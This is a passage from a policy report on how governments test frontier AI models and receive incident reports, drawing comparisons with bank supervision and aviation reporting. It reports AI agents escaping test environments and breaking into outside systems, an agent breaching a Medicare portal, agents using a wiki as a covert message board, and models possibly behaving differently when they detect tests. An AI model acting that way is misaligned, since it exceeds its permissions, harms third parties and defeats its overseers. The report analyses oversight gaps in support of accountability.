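The order requires this access to come with "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the details to the framework, which the White House finished in August but has not published. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court (Section 5), so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a signed agreement or some other law.

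Under the last part of clause (b), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes the government to require a license or approval for releasing a model. The clause limits only Section 3, so agencies keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

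The order concerns only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It also offers the government access to models, but not to companies' test records. The Congressional Research Service says developers who take part may still face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. It warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

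Outsiders can't yet judge how serious these gaps are. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when the White House finished the framework, an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did prevent sharing, AISI could lose access to American models without any change in British policy.

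In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training models with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the US government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of certain safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to provide reports and records, but not the models themselves. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

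### Britain and the European Union

AISI cannot require developers to hand over models, but companies have let it test some of the most capable ones before release, partly because the testing is useful to them. Its staff have found weaknesses in safeguards that developers could then fix, and few other testers have as much experience. AISI's influence therefore depends on continuing to do this work well. That influence is limited because a company with no obligation to AISI can fit the testing around its own release date, as the week AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows.

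Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the EU demand information from AI companies and evaluate their models. These powers have been enforceable since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's answer to an information request is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a company for refusing access or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The power to fine for such answers matters most for test results, because a company then risks a fine for a description that is true but incomplete.

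The EU's powers may be weakest before release, when the information is most valuable. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model. Developers that sign the EU code accept duties that begin before release, including giving outside testers suitable access. Charnock and colleagues conclude that suitable access probably means at least Level 1, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation.

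### What consent and compulsion each obtain

Voluntary arrangements have given governments access and information that would be hard to compel. CAISI has received unreleased models without safeguards, and both CAISI and AISI have seen lists of known weaknesses. A developer's engineers can also help testers get the model working properly, which a hostile company would have little reason to do. A cooperative company can send a model within days, while lawyers on both sides may delay a formal demand.

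But a company that cooperates voluntarily decides which model to send, when to send it and what to leave out. Its reasons for cooperating are weakest when the results are bad. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order set up the structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

A legal duty covers companies that would not volunteer their results, and it applies equally to their competitors, so no company gains an advantage by staying silent. It works best when officials know what to look for, because a company under formal investigation has good reason to answer only the question it was asked. For example, if the AI Office asks for the results of all completed cyber tests, it may not learn about a test that the developer stopped halfway because the model was doing alarmingly well.

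Neither approach deals fully with under-testing. A developer can get a reassuring score by giving the model too little time, poor tools or only a few attempts. It can report only the results obtained with safeguards on. It can also run a test several times and choose which result to send. Suppose the model in the example has a true success rate of exactly 50%. It would, by chance, succeed 8 times or fewer in about a quarter of 20-attempt tests. If the developer ran the whole test three times and reported only the lowest score, it could truthfully report 8 or fewer successes about 58% of the time.

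The government may also receive a weaker model than the one the developer eventually releases. This can happen unintentionally, because developers keep improving a model while outsiders test it. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first on AISI's simulated company network, so an agency that had tested only the first would have badly underestimated the model. The order's 30-day window makes this more likely if a developer keeps training the model during those weeks.

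Test results may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research worried that this was why Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed little deception in Apollo's tests. Transcripts can reveal some of these cases, since a model's written reasoning may refer to being tested. When it doesn't, access to the model's internal calculations may help.

### What a right to inspect would add

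The logs that an AI company's computers keep of each test are the closest equivalent to a bank's loan files. An examiner with the right to see all the logs could find the two tests that the developer left out, count the crashes and ask the engineers why they stopped a test early. She could also check that the government had the right model. Software can compute a short code from a model's files, and the code changes if anything in the files does. If the released model's code doesn't match the tested model's, the examiner knows to ask what changed.

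An AI examiner would need the power to order new tests or run them herself, as well as to inspect records. An examiner can grade a loan again from its file, but records can't show what a model would have done in a test that nobody ran. If the examiner could only inspect records, a developer would have a reason to protect itself by testing less.

Several American proposals move toward inspection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which is partly modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions, would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced AI models, with full access to facilities and models during development. The proposal limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. That limit might reassure developers, but it would be hard to apply. For example, cutting a test short to meet a release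 date is a business decision, but an examiner should ask about it. Bank examiners avoid this dispute because the law lets them look into everything a bank does.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups called for mandatory, independent audits, complaining that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). In July the administration was considering an independent body, similar to FINRA, to vet models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision.

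So far, the companies have agreed only to audits they control. In an accord signed with Trump on September 29, their executives promised to work with "independent auditors" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord mentions no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (Thubron, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). An auditor hired on those terms might find the missing tests, but the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

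Inspection could also reduce the damage from a leak. Bank examiners do much of their reading at the bank, and examiners of AI companies could likewise read transcripts at the developer's offices. They might take away only the score, a description of the test and their own conclusions, so the attack steps would stay on the company's computers. This would work less well if a dispute went to court, where the agency might need the transcripts as evidence.

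## How governments receive incident reports

Officials need to hear within hours if a developer's AI agent has broken into someone else's network and may still be inside. A developer can schedule a test of its model, repeat it and check the result before reporting it, but it doesn't have time for that after a break-in, and it may not yet know how the agent got out or what it took. The first report will be incomplete and probably wrong in places, so a company that expects officials to use anything in the report against it will wait until it is sure.

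An incident report can also amount to an admission of fault, because it may show that somebody left a safeguard off or missed a warning. A government can learn little from a single report. If AI agents at three companies each break into a system with a password found in an old log file, each company may treat it as a one-off. An office that receives all three reports can warn everyone to clear out their logs.

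A single reporting channel can't easily provide speed, candor and lessons for the whole industry. American banks report computer failures and suspected crimes through separate channels, and American aviation has a channel just for learning from mistakes.

### The 36-hour rule for banks

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) has required banks since May 2022 to tell their main federal supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

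The rule covers any event that actually harms a computer system or the secrecy, accuracy or availability of its data, so a botched software update can count as well as an attack. The bank must report the event only if it has materially disrupted the bank's work or is reasonably likely to. For example, the event might leave a large share of customers unable to use their accounts, or shut down a business line whose failure would cost the bank a lot of money. A disruption that could threaten the country's financial stability also counts.

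The 36 hours start when the bank determines that it has had such an incident, which may be well after the attack began. The agencies first proposed starting the period when the bank "believed in good faith" that an incident had occurred, but some banks and trade groups found this too vague. The final wording is clearer, though a bank can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. To make early notice easy, the agencies accept a phone call or an email and do not require an analysis of the cause.

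Supervisors can use even a bare notice to warn other banks, arrange technical help from the Treasury or look for patterns across banks. Most of the 35 comments on the proposal supported it. Four opposed it, arguing that it would be burdensome or duplicate other rules, and that it might distract people trying to fix the problem.

Companies that provide computing and other services to banks must tell each affected bank as soon as possible when an incident has disrupted a service for four hours or more, or is likely to. The provider often can't judge how badly the disruption hurts a particular bank, so the bank decides whether to notify its supervisor. Knowledge of an AI incident can be split in the same way, because the developer can see what its agent did and the victim can see the damage.

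### Suspicious activity reports

A bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. Banks usually report transactions of $5,000 or more that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect involve criminal money, are meant to evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. They must also report suspected crimes by their own staff, whatever the amount. A bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and must phone the authorities at once if the matter is urgent.

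The bank may not reveal to the customer or outsiders that a report exists. Officials are under a similar ban, although a Treasury official has leaked some reports. The secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence.

Federal law also protects the bank and its employees from lawsuits over the report. A customer who turns out to be innocent can't win damages for defamation or breach of confidence, though courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The protection doesn't cover the bank's own misconduct, so a bank that helped launder money is still liable after reporting it.

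Banks risk penalties for failing to report suspicious activity and almost nothing for reporting too much, so they file many reports. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

This design would suit an AI developer that catches a customer trying to make a weapon. The developer could report the customer without alerting them or fearing that they would sue. The design would work much less well when the developer's own agent has done the damage, because the developer would be reporting itself and the outsider would be a victim who needs to know immediately.

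### Aviation's reports without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend, and their airliner hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has received the reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter and add the rest to a public database.

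A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities.

The FAA gives up little by this, because it can still punish violations it discovers through other means. But nobody can tell from voluntary reports how common a mistake is, since some people report more readily than others.

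### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed incident-reporting laws with nearly identical triggers. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- **Theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
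- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from a risk that the law classes as catastrophic, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

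Most of these triggers require someone to have been hurt, and only deception clearly covers a near miss. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not by itself trigger a report.

The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents." These include a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay," but the voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm.

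| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
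| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

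In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If an AI agent endangers a hospital but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer may have no duty to warn anybody unless the agent also deceived the developer.

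The state reports can be very short. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (signed on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert) requires the developer to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states will also include a question about whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to. The EU code, by contrast, requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

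The three state laws exempt these reports from public-records requests. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits over violations of the reporting rules, but neither gives developers anything like the protection a bank gets for filing a suspicious activity report. Every company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face fines for failing to do so.

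New York's incident reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, which licenses and examines state-chartered banks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, creates a new office within the department. The department also enforces cybersecurity rules for financial firms, as Mondaq notes, and those rules already require notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. Large AI developers will pay for the new office, much as banks pay for their supervision.

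The department therefore knows how to handle urgent and confidential reports from companies. But the RAISE Act does not give the new office the right to enter a developer's offices and inspect everything, as a bank examiner can. The office can write regulations to request more information after an incident, which would be a practical way to expand a three-line notice into a report that an engineer could learn from. It would still need to hire engineers to read these reports.

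### One incident against every deadline

Suppose a Californian developer sells a frontier model in New York, Illinois and Europe, and its staff use it as an agent to test software. At 2 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a hosting company's systems, which go down for eight hours.

One of the hosting company's customers is a New York bank, whose account holders can't access their money. Another is a hospital in Belgium, where a nurse working without the electronic records gives a patient the wrong dose and seriously injures him. At 10 a.m. the bank determines that it has had a reportable incident. The hosting company traces the attack to the developer, which it calls on Wednesday. By noon that day the developer has confirmed that its agent was responsible, heard about the patient and shut the agent down.

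| Deadline | Who must report, and to whom | What the reporter knows by then | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, January 12, 10 p.m. | The bank, to its federal supervisor (36 hours) | Its hosting company failed, for unknown reasons | When accounts went down, how many customers lost access, the name of the host and a contact |
| Thursday, January 14, noon | The developer, to a suitable authority (24 hours, imminent danger) | The agent posted working passwords for a second hospital on a public website | Which hospital is exposed, where the passwords are and how to block them |
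| Saturday, January 16, noon | The developer, to New York and Illinois (72 hours) | The agent caused the outage, but nobody knows how it got out | The date, why the event qualifies, what happened, that the use was internal, the exact model version and what is still unknown |
| Monday, January 18 | The developer, to the EU AI Office (5 days, cybersecurity breach) | The agent escaped through a badly configured test server | The sequence of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the repairs so far |
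| Thursday, January 28 | The developer, to California (15 days) | An alarm went off on January 11 and nobody read it; two other servers have the same fault | The cause, the missed alarm, the other faulty servers and the repairs, with the same additions sent to New York and Illinois |

Some of the contents in the last column go beyond what the laws require. California's law requires no more detail after 15 days than New York's does after 72 hours, so its longer deadline gives the developer time to find the cause without requiring the developer to report it. A better arrangement would be a brief warning at once and a full explanation later, as in the EU code.

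If an AI agent causes an outage at a bank, the bank's supervisor might hear about the outage on Tuesday without knowing that the agent caused it. The agent's developer might find out on Wednesday but have no duty to tell a bank supervisor. Unless officials compare the bank's report with the developer's, they could spend days treating one incident as two.

The deadlines also depend heavily on the patient's injury. If the nurse had noticed the mistake in time, the developer would probably not have had to report to any of the three states, even though the agent would still have broken in and the second hospital's passwords would still have been public. The developer's lawyers might still argue that no report is due because the nurse's error caused the injury. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois makes it harder to delay a report while that is disputed.

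### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a report can take when no law sets a deadline. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

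OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had documented the breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Its email, sent at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that the model had run commands on the server without a password and read parts of internal files, but that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

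Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that Albanese also told Sam Altman of his disappointment, and that three other government systems might have been compromised. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government added to it. The email sat unread for about a day and a half, and Services Australia's security staff took another week to get the news to the prime minister's office. Governments that set a reporting deadline also need someone to monitor the reporting address at night, and a rule about whom that person must tell.

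None of the AI laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the breach. California's was in force, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the published account does not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force and would have excluded the breach for the same reason. If the breach had counted, the latest deadlines, counted from August 12, would have been August 15 in New York and Illinois and August 27 in California. These dates are well before OpenAI's email, but the reports would have gone to American state offices, and the laws would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

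In Europe, OpenAI could have argued that reading some internal files did not amount to serious harm. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have supported a report by August 17, but the code is voluntary and the Act might not cover an agent used internally. The American bank rule would not have helped, because it applies to material disruptions, which a quiet intrusion may not cause, and it places the duty to report on the victim, who had noticed nothing.

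The Medicare incident was one of many. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In September, after it emerged that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events." Under the laws' definitions, he is right about cases where an agent broke rules without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer in a dangerous way.

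The states might still hear about some cases indirectly. Large developers must send each state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A careful developer would mention repeated agent escapes in that summary. But a quarterly summary comes too late to help a victim, and a developer could conclude that a break-in at a statistics portal was irrelevant to catastrophic risk.

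OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misbehavior that does not look like an ordinary security incident. It promised to publish a framework, but a company that writes its own framework can decide what to leave out. It would be more useful to widen the legal reporting requirement to cover any unauthorized access by a developer's agent to an outsider's system, and to require the developer to tell the system's owner as well as the government.

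Even that would not fix late discovery. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice what its models had done during cybersecurity tests in the spring. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that doesn't look for incidents never triggers it. Bank supervisors can address this problem by examining how a bank monitors its systems, but none of the state reporting offices has a clear power to do the same at an AI company.

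### Pooling what companies report

The state laws require some pooling of incident information. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about the incidents it reviews. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. There may be very little to combine, because the triggers for reporting an incident are so narrow.

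*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much broader exchange, in which developers would report incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards to government, other developers and independent experts. Details of training and model design would go only to government, which would remove one reason for companies to refuse. Only developers that contributed would receive information from the others. This would give companies a reason to join and prevent free riding, but it could leave a careless developer unaware of a danger that everyone else had already found. Urgent warnings should probably go to all developers, and only detailed lessons should be limited to contributors.

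There is some demand for such an exchange. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways to improve AI security. Trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The group was small and selected, and its ranking doesn't show that companies would contribute.

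METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents but only two that companies taking part in an early 2026 assessment shared anonymously. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often, because Anthropic may have published more. If so, an official who ranked companies by such a list would be punishing the most open one.

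Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, so a detail about a model's tools or the date of an escape may identify one. A shared report could leave out those details and still describe the failure, such as an agent finding a password in a log file and using it to leave a test environment. Other developers could then check their own logs without knowing whose agent it was.

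The states have also placed the recipient of reports close to the prosecutor, whereas aviation keeps the two apart. In Illinois, the attorney general, who can seek the fines, receives every incident report. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. This makes sense for incidents that have injured people, which aviation's scheme also excludes. For near misses, a developer's engineers would have more reason to report to a body that cannot fine their employer, such as a technical institute that removes the names before anyone else reads the report.

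## How the law protects bank examination records

In the United States, several laws together protect bank examination records. A regulation bars the bank from disclosing them, and a public-records law lets the agency that examines the bank refuse requests from journalists. A rule made by judges helps the agency resist demands from plaintiffs, and criminal statutes deter its staff from leaking. Each of these protections has gaps, so a record that a journalist can't obtain may still be disclosed in court.

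### Records that the supervisor controls

A Federal Reserve regulation, *§ 261.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information "created or obtained in furtherance of the Board's supervisory, investigatory, or enforcement activities" and "any information derived from or related to such information." CSI includes examination reports and supervisors' letters. Federal Reserve staff have treated even the fact that an examination will take place as CSI, according to Thomson Reuters' *A Practical Guide to the Bank Examiner Privilege*.

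The definition applies to the information wherever it is kept. If a bank's board minutes summarize an examiner's criticism, that passage is CSI even though the bank wrote and keeps the minutes. The bank can't publish the passage, even to correct a false rumor. The OCC has a similar rule. *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016) explains that nobody may disclose the OCC's nonpublic information without the agency's approval or a federal court order. In 1997 a bank faced an order to produce 12 years of examination reports for a judge to inspect privately. The OCC directed the bank's lawyers not to comply and wrote that handing over the reports would violate federal law.

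A bank's own business records fall outside the definition as long as they contain no CSI. Suppose a loan officer writes a memo about a struggling hotel and the bank gives an examiner a copy. The examiner's copy is CSI, but the one in the bank's files is not, and someone suing the bank can demand the original. Without this exception, a bank could hide any awkward document by sending a copy to its supervisor. Final enforcement orders that the law requires the agency to publish are also outside the definition.

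Each agency writes, and can revise, its own rules on confidential supervisory information. Mondaq's *Nofziger and Raice Recommend FDIC Modernize Rules Governing Confidential Supervisory Information* describes a 2026 call for the FDIC to revise its rules.

### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 requires federal agencies to release records that people request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 8 covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that an agency that supervises financial institutions prepares, commissions or uses.

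The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, first interpreted those words in a case about consumer loans. In 1976 the nonprofit Consumers Union learned that OCC examiners had found many New England banks breaking the Truth in Lending rules, which govern what lenders must tell borrowers. The OCC had published the general results without naming the banks, and Consumers Union asked for the reports. It argued that Congress had written Exemption 8 to prevent runs on banks and that these violations had no bearing on a bank's solvency. The D.C. Circuit (1978) agreed that the main purpose of Exemption 8 was to protect banks' security but held that its wording covered these reports too.

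Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright accepted the result but doubted the policy behind it. He thought withholding facts for fear the public would misunderstand them fit badly with a law about open government. He also questioned whether banks would stop cooperating, since the OCC had many ways to compel them.

Courts have continued to read the exemption broadly. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 8*, a guide to the case law, lists decisions that applied it to stockbrokers, debt collectors and an investment adviser. Courts have also protected the records of banks that no longer exist. A closed bank can't suffer a run, so those decisions depend on the exemption's other purpose, keeping bankers candid with examiners. Federal courts in Washington let agencies withhold facts as well as opinions, though some courts elsewhere have refused to protect purely factual material.

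Congress limited Exemption 8 for bank failures that cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agency's inspector general must write a report on each one, and the agency must release it on request. The agency can't use Exemption 8 to remove anything about the bank except what would identify its customers. ACUS's *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act*, a recommendation from a federal body that studies agency procedure, would narrow the exemption further. It would keep protection for examination reports on open banks but limit it for quarterly financial statements, which are mostly public already.

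Since 2016 an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. The leading case on that requirement for Exemption 8 involves HSBC, which in 2012 accepted responsibility for failing to control money laundering and for dealing with sanctioned customers. Prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution if the bank reformed under an independent monitor. In January 2015 the monitor wrote a confidential report of more than 1,000 pages, and in 2019 the journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed sued for a copy.

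A trial judge let the government withhold the entire report. The appeals court sent the case back because the government had not explained how releasing each portion would cause harm, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Leopold v. DOJ* (2024). The trial judge then read the report himself, with redactions that a judge in an earlier case had made. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), he again ruled for the government but rejected some of its reasons.

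He thought further redactions could deal with the risk that criminals would exploit the weaknesses described in the report. He also saw no explanation of why failings from 2015 would still shake confidence in HSBC. He doubted that disclosure would lead a bank in HSBC's position to deny a monitor access, because HSBC had agreed to cooperate or face prosecution. He accepted that disclosure would make employees answer more guardedly, which justified withholding findings based on their answers but not the report's "mundane" sections. He withheld the mundane sections as well because a British regulator had sworn that it might stop giving confidential material to American agencies if courts could release it.

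So even a judge who took the candor argument seriously did not think it justified complete secrecy on its own. The evidence before him was also limited to predictions by HSBC and government officials, all of whom wanted the report to stay secret. The case was on appeal again in July 2026, when the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the government. They warned that if the court ordered even partial release, banks and examiners "would predictably sanitize their discussions" and avoid creating written records.

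### Lawsuits against banks

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders, a process called discovery. Exemption 8 doesn't determine what a plaintiff can obtain this way, so federal judges have developed the bank examination privilege, which lets a supervisor keep some of its communications out of lawsuits.

The standard account of the bank examination privilege is the D.C. Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a group of banks, claimed that its officers had misled them about loan losses as the New England property market fell. They wanted the examination reports as evidence of what the officers knew. A trial judge ordered the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to hand over the reports, largely because Fleet already had copies, and advised the agencies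 to stop sending such documents to banks.

The appeals court rejected that reasoning. Examiners send a bank their report so that the bank can respond to the criticism, and a privilege that ended on delivery would be worthless. To show how informal supervision is, the court noted that in 1991 the OCC supervised about 3,800 national banks and issued only 83 orders to stop a practice, so it must have settled most disagreements by discussion.

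The bank examination privilege belongs to the agency, and a bank can't defend it without the agency's support. It protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not facts. In the Fleet case, the appeals court upheld an order to release the factual parts of examiners' interview notes. A judge can still order the agency to release opinions for good cause. According to the American Bar Association's *Ten Key Points About the Bank Examination Privilege*, the agency must first prove that the privilege applies, and the person who wants the records must then prove good cause.

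In a hypothetical case, a bank receives an OCC report in February saying that 14 of 60 sampled office loans are at least 90 days overdue. The examiner writes that the bank should set aside another $200 million for losses and that its chief credit officer avoids bad news. In March the bank tells investors that its office loans are sound. In July it announces heavy losses, and shareholders sue under federal securities law.

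The shareholders can get the 60 loan files from the bank because they are the bank's own business records. The bank refuses to provide the report, so the shareholders ask the OCC. *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (Presnell on Privileges, 2022) describes a real case in which the Federal Reserve denied a similar request, saying that the documents were irrelevant and that the plaintiffs could prove their case with other evidence. If the OCC gives the same answer, the shareholders can ask a federal judge to order disclosure.

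The judge reads the report privately. The number of overdue loans is a fact, so the privilege doesn't cover it. For the examiner's two opinions, the judge must weigh at least five factors from the 1992 decision:

- **Relevance:** The $200 million opinion matters a great deal, because the executives received it a month before they reassured investors. The remark about the credit officer matters less.
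- **Other evidence:** The loan files show that borrowers were late but not that anyone had warned the executives. This favors disclosure unless the bank's own emails show that they knew.
- **Seriousness of the case:** A large fraud claim by many investors favors disclosure.
- **The government's role:** The OCC is not a party to the suit and nobody accuses it of misconduct, which favors secrecy.
- **Future timidity:** Examiners may write less frankly if they expect plaintiffs' lawyers to read their reports. This concern is greater for the remark about a named officer than for a figure.

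A judge could reasonably release the $200 million opinion, black out the remark and forbid the shareholders' lawyers to show the report to anyone else. Another could reasonably withhold both opinions, and neither the examiner nor the bank could have known in February which would happen. The outcome can also vary within one case. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Crowe Horwath LLP* (2018), which arose from a bank failure, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the privilege covered a group of documents but ordered some of them released for good cause.

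### Why banks can't rely on the privilege

Eric Epstein, a lawyer who has written a treatise on the privilege, thinks the balancing of factors is only part of the problem. In *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, Epstein (2017) also criticizes how federal courts decide whether the privilege applies at all. They go by the type of lawsuit rather than by whether the examiner was federal or state. If the claim is under federal law, the federal privilege applies even to a state examiner's records. If a federal court is hearing a state-law claim because the parties come from different states, state privilege law applies even to a federal examiner's records.

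State rules vary widely. Washington allows disclosure only of the portions of examination records that are relevant and that the plaintiff can't obtain elsewhere, while Delaware bars its supervisor's confidential information from civil suits altogether. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 1934 that examiners' duty of secrecy did not stop state officials from testifying in court.

If the hypothetical shareholders had sued under Kentucky law, they might have obtained the whole report. In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, a federal court in Kentucky held in 2015 that FDIC and Federal Reserve examination records had no protection because Kentucky law provided none. The agencies asked the court to reconsider, but the parties settled and the court vacated its decision. The rule can also expose state supervisors' records. In a fraud case under federal law, a federal court in Texas ordered the release of West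 Virginia examination records that West Virginia law would have kept secret.

Supervisors can't ensure that examination records stay confidential just by writing stricter regulations, because an agency doesn't create a privilege in court by declaring its records "privileged," as Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)* points out. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1993 that a judge may not rely only on the Federal Reserve's regulation on confidential supervisory information to find documents privileged. A bank can therefore face a regulator that forbids disclosure and a judge who orders it. In a case described in WBK's *Litigation Developments*, a court ordered a bank to produce about 18,500 documents it had withheld, finding that the privilege did not apply and that the regulations of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did not override federal discovery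 rules.

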